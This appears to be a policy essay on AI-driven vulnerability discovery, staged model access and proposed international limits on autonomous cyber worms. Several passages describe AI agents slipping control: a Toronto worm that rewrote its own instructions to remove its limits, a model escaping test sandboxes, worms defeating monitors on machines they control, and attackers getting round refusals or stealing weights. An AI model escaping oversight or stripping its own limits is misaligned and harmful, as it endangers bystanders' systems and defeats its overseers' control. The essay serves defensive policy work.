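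No state is publicly known to have built attack tools because of another country's flaw-finding programme, and states already had strong reasons to build them. Governments may also overestimate the value of attack. An essay from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that there is no evidence that attacking is the best course in cyber security, and that researchers have become confused about how to measure the balance between attack and defence.

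### What favours defenders

Software makers have an advantage over attackers because they have the source code, can scan it openly, and can repair flaws before selling the product. Companies used Claude Security, a scanning tool that ran on a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in about three weeks. By that time, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first includes minor flaws. But Anthropic thinks companies were faster largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Defenders of open-source software also have less of an advantage because attackers can read the code too.

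A repair is also permanent, so an attacker who relied on the flaw has to find another. Halstead and Righetti expect defenders to start benefiting about 6 to 12 months after AI tools become available, as software that its makers tested with AI replaces older versions. They expect the risk of worms to rise in the first two weeks to three months after a more capable model comes out, because AI can speed up writing patches much more than installing them.

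Attackers would probably build or obtain flaw-finding tools even if defenders did not. The security specialist Bruce Schneier denies in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the Mythos model is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. If he is right, attackers with ordinary models can already do much of what Mythos can.

Other evidence suggests that Mythos did have a lead, at least for a time. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulations of multi-step attacks, though these test other skills besides finding flaws. When Anthropic had teams of 45 agents search 15 open-source projects, the Mythos team found 266 vulnerabilities and the Opus 4.8 team found 41.

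### How the balance changes as both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model to ask who gains when both sides get better at finding flaws. Suppose that a system contains N flaws, an attacker finds A of them, and a defender finds and repairs D. If both sides find flaws at random and independently, the number that the attacker can still use is on average

A·(N − D)/N

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender search for them independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10, the attacker can use 9 on average. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90, the attacker can use only 9 again, because the defender has repaired nearly everything. Improvements that reach both sides equally therefore favour the attacker until each can find half of the flaws, and favour the defender after that.

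The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that each side finds flaws at a steady rate until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern still holds with diminishing returns and when the two sides find some of the same flaws. More overlap favours the defender, because the defender then repairs more of the flaws the attacker has found. To win in the long run, the defender must also find flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

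Anthropic's experiment gives some idea of the overlap. Besides the Mythos team, the researchers ran separate Mythos agents that did not communicate and searched only assigned parts of the code. These found 21 vulnerabilities, 12 of which the team also found. If a defender had used the team and an attacker the separate agents, the attacker would have had 9 flaws that the defender had missed. If they had swapped methods, the attacker would have had 254. Two sides with the same model can therefore end up with very different lists of flaws. Anthropic does not claim that teamwork alone made the difference, because the team used about four times as much computing and could search more of the code.

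The assumption that matters most in 2026 is that defenders repair everything they find. If they repair only a share f, the attacker can use

A·(N − f·D)/N

flaws. When both sides improve equally, this number ever starts to fall only if f is more than one-half. By November 2026 maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. At that rate, an attacker and a defender who each found all 100 flaws would leave the attacker with about 88 usable ones. The share should rise as maintainers deal with recent reports, but until it passes one-half, better discovery on both sides keeps favouring attackers in this model.

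### Staged access and Project Glasswing

Staged access is meant to give defenders a lead by letting vetted organisations use a capable model before others can. Project Glasswing is the best-documented test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Anthropic also committed $100 million in usage credits for the model.

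In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Halstead and Righetti appear to have given the size of this expansion, 150, as the size of the initial group. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

The participating organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Most public information about repairs comes from Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software. The May figures below are from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures are from Anthropic.

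| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. Even patched flaws may still be exploitable, because users may not have installed the patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

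Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders can find a flaw while Anthropic's report is waiting, attackers may be able to as well, so slow reporting also carries a risk.

Anthropic plans to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90 from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to patch a flaw before attackers find it, but if they miss the deadline, attackers will learn the details of an unpatched flaw. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch as of May, so 30 days is feasible for a maintainer with a few reports but may not be for one with dozens. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a manageable pace before sending many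 reports to one project.

Anthropic has since widened access. In October it merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and set up three access levels, according to Todd (*Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). A month later it introduced Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding vulnerabilities and escapes from test environments less often (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

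OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It verifies users' identities before lifting some restrictions on security work. The company has also introduced a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI does not seem to have published a count of repaired flaws like Anthropic's, so the two programmes are hard to compare.

### Would a four-month head start be enough?

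Halstead and Righetti asked the experts and superforecasters in their survey to compare three ways of releasing a model that could help many hackers write elite exploits:

- **Unrestricted release:** anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards.
- **Closed model with safeguards:** users reach the model through the company's servers, and it refuses requests to find vulnerabilities or write exploits.
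- **Head start for defenders:** four large software companies and three vetted groups of security testers get an unrestricted version for four months, while the public gets the closed version. After that, anyone can download the model without safeguards.

The median respondent in each group preferred either alternative to unrestricted release. But respondents disagreed widely about how much either alternative would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, and some expected only a small effect.

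Many people expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Skilled attackers could get round a model's refusals, or steal its weights and sell exploits as a service. Running the model on company servers would help staff notice suspicious use, but they would still struggle to tell a criminal from a legitimate researcher.

Respondents often doubted that four months would be long enough, because defenders have so much software to protect and so many flaws to prioritise. Some added that the later unrestricted release would cancel much of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model for years.

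A rough calculation supports the doubts about time. If a patch takes two weeks to write, the average for serious flaws in Anthropic's May report, and installation follows the 30-day curve, 90 per cent of machines will have the patch 83 days after the maintainer receives a report. Defenders would therefore have only the first 37 days of a head start of about 120 days to find, check and report the flaws.

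Anthropic has kept the weights of Mythos private and released Fable to the public with safeguards, so it has not followed the survey's third option. Defenders' lead therefore lasts until another developer releases a comparable model without safeguards, or until somebody steals one, rather than ending on a fixed date.

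## Proposed limits on autonomous cyber operations

Existing law does not prohibit states from building worms, and no rule deals specifically with how states must control them. Proposals to fill this gap range from a complete ban on cyber weapons to a duty to warn other countries when an operation goes wrong. The table compares the main proposals on four criteria.

| Proposal | Can other countries observe compliance? | Does it bind criminals? | Does it work after someone copies the code? | Cost to defenders |
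|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all cyber weapons | No | Not in practice | No | High, because testers lose their tools |
| Standards for responsible operations | Partly, after an operation | No | No | Low |
| Approval by senior officials | Rarely, because approvals are secret | No | No | Low |
| Red lines around certain targets | Only when someone finds an intrusion | No | No | Low |
| Limits written into the code | Only by analysing a captured copy | No | Until somebody removes them | Low |
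| Stronger defences and manual backups | Not relevant | Works without their consent | Yes | High |
| Identity checks for buyers of computing power | Partly, through audits | Yes, unless they steal it | Not on stolen machines | Moderate |
| Strict liability for states | Only if investigators identify the state | No | Unclear | Low |
| Duty to report incidents | Silence is hard to detect | No | Yes, if the warning helps people patch | Low |
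| Rule against uncontrolled self-propagation | Often, from where copies turn up | No | No | Low, but it rules out counter-worms |

### A ban on cyber weapons

In *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, the law professor Kenneth Anderson (2016) asked why campaigners wanted to ban killer robots but had no "Ban Killer Apps" campaign against cyber weapons. He meant this as a challenge, since he opposes a ban on killer robots and thinks the existing law of armed conflict can deal with them.

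Anderson thought cyber weapons were a more urgent danger than autonomous physical weapons because states were already using them, small teams or even individuals could build them, and code that copied itself could have uncontrollable effects far from any battlefield. A robot can do harm only where it is, and its software cannot make more robots. Autonomous physical weapons have spread since he wrote, but they still have these limits.

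Anderson hypothesized that governments had not campaigned for limits out of self-interest. Many states could build cyber weapons and wanted to keep the option, while only a few could build advanced autonomous weapons, so the others had reason to restrain them. Undark's *Forget Killer Robots*, which brought his question to a wider audience in 2018, suggests a simpler cause. The United Nations talks grew out of a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" and moved to a forum that normally handles weapons such as mines, so they concentrated on hardware from the start.

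Anderson rejects the idea that nobody campaigns for a ban on cyber weapons because it could not work, since robotics is also a civilian technology that states could secretly turn into weapons. But a ban would be harder to make work for code. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a ban would fail because cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, inspection would make exploits useless by revealing them, and leaked code spreads quickly. Criminals and rogue states, which take the greatest risks, would ignore a ban.

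Dubber and Lazar also warn that a ban could make defenders complacent and draw money away from defence, but they give no example of a ban doing so. The more certain drawback is that a ban on possession would take exploits away from the people who use them to test networks.

### Standards for how states operate

In *Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021), Adams, Aitel and colleagues propose that states keep their hacking tools but be judged by how they use them. They compare two espionage campaigns. The Russian officers who hid code in SolarWinds software disabled almost all of their backdoors without using them and concentrated on selected targets. The Chinese operators who attacked Microsoft Exchange left backdoors on every vulnerable server they could find and protected them with easily guessed passwords, so criminals could use them too.

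Under the proposed standards, states would test their tools before use, choose targets carefully and keep criminals out of their backdoors. They would also avoid going through sensitive equipment to reach targets, such as the medical devices Russian hackers had used this way. A worm would have clear boundaries, check each machine before acting and have a kill switch that its operator could use at any time.

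This approach is appealing because investigators can observe some of the conduct it covers, such as weak passwords on a backdoor or infections on thousands of unrelated servers, without entering a military laboratory. Rivals would also have to give up only careless methods, which is easier to accept than giving up espionage. But Adams and colleagues admit that it would not improve "blatantly dangerous behavior in the near term". The German think tank DGAP notes that states still have no commonly accepted framework for what makes a cyberattack responsible.

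Bellovin, Landau and Lin (2017), in *Limiting the undesired impact of cyber weapons*, recommend that attackers conceal or encrypt their code so that others cannot reuse it, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check the code for a kill switch or an end date. Their other remedy is for the attacker to disclose the vulnerability once the weapon has served its purpose, so that potential victims can patch it. Disclosure would make everyone safer, but the attacker would lose an exploit that might still work elsewhere. *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), a blog post on a draft of the paper, objected that history did not support the draft's conclusions about preventing the spread of such weapons.

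### Senior approval and red lines

In 2026 another group of researchers proposed rules for AI agents able to run sophisticated hacking campaigns for weeks or months without supervision. They thought a blanket ban was unlikely to succeed soon, partly because even responsible governments would want these agents for tasks such as spying on illegal weapons programmes. They proposed instead that a president or minister approve each high-risk operation after reading a written risk assessment, and that legislators oversee these operations through classified briefings.

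This would make somebody responsible for asking how an agent might escape control. However, a rival government could not see whether the approval had taken place or the assessment was honest. The researchers also want a person to supervise any agent sent to destroy physical systems and be able to override it immediately. Elsewhere, they expect many agents to work without regular contact with an operator, because messages could reveal the agents. A state that followed the supervision rule would have to give up some of the operations where autonomy is most useful.

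The same researchers want states to promise not to use autonomous agents against hospitals, energy grids or nuclear command systems. The case is strongest for nuclear command systems. Some military networks may serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an agent sent to disable conventional systems could accidentally reach nuclear ones. A government that found the agent in its nuclear systems might have very little time to decide whether a nuclear attack was coming.

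A promise not to attack certain targets does not prevent malware from spreading to them by accident. NotPetya infected an American hospital network that its operators may not have targeted. To cover such cases, the promise would have to apply to where an agent spreads as well as to where its operators send it. Compliance would still be difficult to observe, because spying on a power company and preparing to attack it can look alike.

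### Limits written into a worm

Malware writers have built limits into their code for decades. In *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation*, Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013) surveyed 18 examples from 1982 to 2012. They distinguish passive controls, in which the code responds to conditions it detects, from active controls, in which a person sends it instructions. They wrote for states that want to obey the law of armed conflict, and acknowledge that their framework is of little use against malware writers who do not care about that law.

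**End dates** limit how long a worm is active but not how far it spreads before then. The MyDoom worm of 2004, for example, was programmed to stop spreading on a set date. A worm that doubles every two days and expires after 30 days can double 15 times, which turns one infection into about 33,000 if it does not run short of targets. An end date is therefore a useful backstop against a slow worm, but it does almost nothing to contain one as fast as Slammer.

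Making a worm check its target before it attacks can greatly reduce the harm it does, as it did with Stuxnet, but such checks depend on accurate intelligence. Bellovin and colleagues give the example of a foreign ministry's mail server that the health ministry also uses. A worm could correctly identify that server and still cut off the health ministry's email.

They also consider having hospitals and other protected sites mark their computers so that worms can recognise them. But a military computer could carry a false mark, and a worm that looked for the mark might reveal itself. Publishing a list of protected addresses could also expose a secret military facility that shared a site with a protected one.

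A precise check can reveal the malware author's intentions. Raymond and colleagues point out that if Iran had analysed Stuxnet before it damaged any centrifuges, its checks might have shown the Iranians what to protect. The makers of Gauss, spying software discovered in 2012, avoided this by encrypting its payload so that only a machine with a particular configuration could unlock it. Such encryption is an unusually strong limit, because the payload cannot run anywhere else. In Gauss, it also kept researchers from finding out what the payload did, so they could not have judged whether it complied with any rule.

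**Caps on copying** often limit how many copies each infection makes rather than the total number of infections. The Melissa virus of 1999 sent itself to no more than 50 of each victim's contacts, but if only one recipient in ten had opened the message, each infection would still have caused five more. Stuxnet's cap had the same weakness. Raymond and colleagues say the cap did not work, whereas Langner argues that the worm spread as designed, but infections could have multiplied in either case.

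A better cap would also limit the number of generations. If each copy may make three more and copying stops after four generations, the total cannot exceed 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121. Enforcing this cap does not require any copy to track the total, but it works only if every copy accurately counts its generation and the copies it has made, and stops at both limits.

### The kill-switch dilemma

A military kill switch must work for its owner but not for the enemy. Anyone could trigger WannaCry's switch by registering a particular web address, and a state would not want an opponent to be able to end its operation so easily.

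Cryptography can solve part of this problem. The owner signs the stop order with a secret key, and each copy of the worm carries a public key that can only check signatures. An enemy who takes the worm apart can therefore see how it recognises a stop order but cannot forge one.

Getting the stop order to every copy of the worm is much harder. A copy on a closed network may never receive it, and defenders may block the worm's connections without knowing that the order depends on them. Iran's telecommunications provider cut off Stuxnet's servers in this way. The owner may also hesitate to send the order because it could reveal who released the worm.

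The designer could make each copy of the worm stop unless it regularly receives signed permission to continue. Copies that lost contact with their owner would then stop, whereas a worm that runs until it is told to stop might keep spreading with no way to stop it. But an enemy could also stop the worm too easily, by blocking the connection, and the worm could not operate for long on a closed network.

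The second design is clearly safer for bystanders. The researchers who proposed the 2026 rules also favour automatic shutdown in doubtful cases, because they think losing control of an agent would do more harm than a failed operation. Armed forces planning to disable an enemy's radars might disagree. An owner that had lost control could also publish the signed stop order, so that defenders could send it to any copies they found.

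### Code that can remove its own limits

Adams and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, in almost all cases, "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". The claim is reasonable if "smarter" means better at recognising the right target, but it is much less reassuring if the worm can also change its own instructions, as the AI-driven worm in Toronto did after failed attempts.

A limit on spreading can fail to contain an outbreak even if it works in almost every copy. Suppose that one copy in a thousand removes its limit, perhaps while fixing something else. The chance that at least one copy does so is 11 per cent among 121 copies and more than 99 per cent among 5,000. The copies that keep the limit stop spreading, but the one without it continues to multiply and passes on the altered code.

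One suggested safeguard is a second program that the agent cannot alter, which watches the agent and destroys it if it behaves strangely. In a laboratory, researchers can run this monitor on hardware the agent never touches. But when the agent is a worm on a stranger's computer, the monitor has to run on a machine that the worm may fully control, and the worm is built mainly to get past security software.

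Encrypting the payload with a key derived from the target system, as Gauss did, would still work after some changes to the rest of the code, because a modified copy would still lack the key. But a worm that uses an AI model to write code might create a new payload instead of unlocking the old one. External limits on what such a worm can reach, such as network barriers, deserve more trust than instructions it carries.

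### Measures that need no cooperation from the attacker

Dubber and Lazar think states will build autonomous cyber agents anyway, and that a rogue one could be harder to stop than a rogue robot. A robot eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software that copies itself can keep running on other people's machines. They want governments to prevent such agents from leaking and to avoid giving them to proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to control them. They also ask researchers to weigh the risks before publishing the weights of models that can hack by themselves.

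Their other remedies would work even after the code had spread. Operators of power and water systems would divide their networks, keep manual controls that work without a computer, and store important records offline. These measures would help against a criminal's worm as much as a state's, and nobody would have to know who released it. Defenders would have to pay for all of them, however, and Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that organisations have long neglected the same advice because of expense and complexity. The measures could therefore pass the first three tests and still fail for lack of funding.

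Identity checks for buyers of computing power would shift some of the burden to cloud companies, which now check little beyond a customer's means of payment. Stricter checks could also cover AI agents that open accounts themselves, and providers could slow or suspend suspicious accounts before taking more drastic action. This is one of the few proposals that would directly hinder criminals. Its main weakness is that criminals can use stolen accounts or run models on machines they have broken into, as the Toronto worm did.

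Checks on purchases of computing power should be more effective against someone training a large model, which takes thousands of closely connected chips, than against someone running a small one. They could also delay legitimate work by security researchers and small companies. Requiring checks only for large purchases would reduce this burden without losing much protection, since small purchases are the easiest to replace with stolen machines.

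### Liability and notification

Under strict liability, a state would have to pay for the damage its cyber operation caused even if it had been careful and had not intended the damage. The paper that proposed the 2026 rules suggests that governments consider strict liability for high-risk autonomous operations. Space law has a precedent in a 1972 convention that makes a state liable, without proof of fault, for damage its space objects cause on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

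The author of a worm can deny responsibility, whereas everyone knew who owned the satellite. Strict liability would end disputes about intent but not the harder disputes about who released the worm. It could still influence governments that expect investigators to identify them eventually, because a worm that spread too far would be a financial risk as well as an embarrassment.

It is harder to decide whether the rule should cover attacks that reuse a state's leaked code. If it covered only a state's own operations, the United States would owe nothing for WannaCry, although the worm relied on an exploit stolen from the NSA. Extending the rule to leaked tools would give governments a strong reason to guard their exploits or report the vulnerabilities sooner, but also a strong reason to reject the treaty.

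A duty to notify would require a state that lost control of an agent to warn others. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed to a similar duty in a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents. A government might stay silent about a runaway worm, because other countries can detect radiation from a nuclear accident but may never find out who was responsible for the worm. Admitting responsibility could also expose an intelligence operation.

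A state could reduce these harms by privately warning the software's maker, as the NSA did before WannaCry. The resulting patch blocked the exploit no matter who used it, so the warning still helped after the exploit had leaked. A warning sent after a worm's release would help only if the worm spread slowly.

### A rule against uncontrolled self-propagation

States could agree not to release code that spreads beyond a defined set of machines or that they cannot reliably stop, instead of banning cyber weapons. This would turn part of the advice from Adams and colleagues into a prohibition. It also resembles the simplest control that Raymond and colleagues list, which is to infect each target separately instead of using self-replicating code.

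The case for such a rule is that it would restrict self-propagation, the feature most likely to harm bystanders, and leave most espionage alone. Spies who want documents from a few ministries have little need to infect thousands of computers. Governments also have a selfish reason to agree, because a worm they release can spread back and damage their own companies, as NotPetya did in Russia. The rule would apply only to release, so security testers could keep their tools and researchers could build worms on isolated networks.

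Violations would also be easier to detect than under a ban on possession. When copies of the same worm appear in dozens of countries, outsiders can see that it has spread without inspecting anyone's arsenal, though they would still have to identify its author. AI-driven worms that vary their attacks would be harder to recognise as one outbreak, so the rule would be easiest to enforce against conventional worms.

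No such rule appears to be in either of the main texts from international talks in late 2026, the Geneva experts' description of autonomous weapons and the Pall Mall guidelines for hacking companies. The UN's Global Mechanism could consider the rule as a voluntary norm, which would avoid the long negotiation a treaty requires.

The word "uncontrolled" would be open to dispute. Stuxnet's makers could have called it controlled because it had built-in limits, yet it reached about 100,000 computers. If a rule required only that malware include limits, states could comply with weak ones. Judging a worm by where it actually spread would be stricter and easier to verify. A state could then break the rule by accident, but that seems fair because the owners of infected computers had no say in the risk.

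Armed forces would object that some valuable targets are on closed networks, where self-propagation may be the only practical way in. An exception for closed military networks would meet part of this objection, but Stuxnet showed that a worm can escape from a closed network. The states with the most advanced hacking programmes would lose the most from a strict rule, and the rule would have little effect unless they accepted it.

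The rule would also forbid counter-worms and the AI programs that some researchers would release to hunt a rogue AI. Welchia, a counter-worm, disrupted networks in 2003, so defenders would lose little by giving up such worms. An exception for a catastrophic emergency might be justified, but it would need to be very narrow, since almost any government can describe its own worm as defensive.

One objection to the rule is that criminals would not obey it, since breaking into computers is already illegal. This objection matters less today than it may later. Halstead and Righetti estimated that, without further AI progress, nearly all the yearly risk of a major worm attack would come from states, which a norm can at least influence. If AI lets many lone hackers build such worms, the rule will cover a shrinking share of the risk, and defence will depend more on patches, divided networks and backups.
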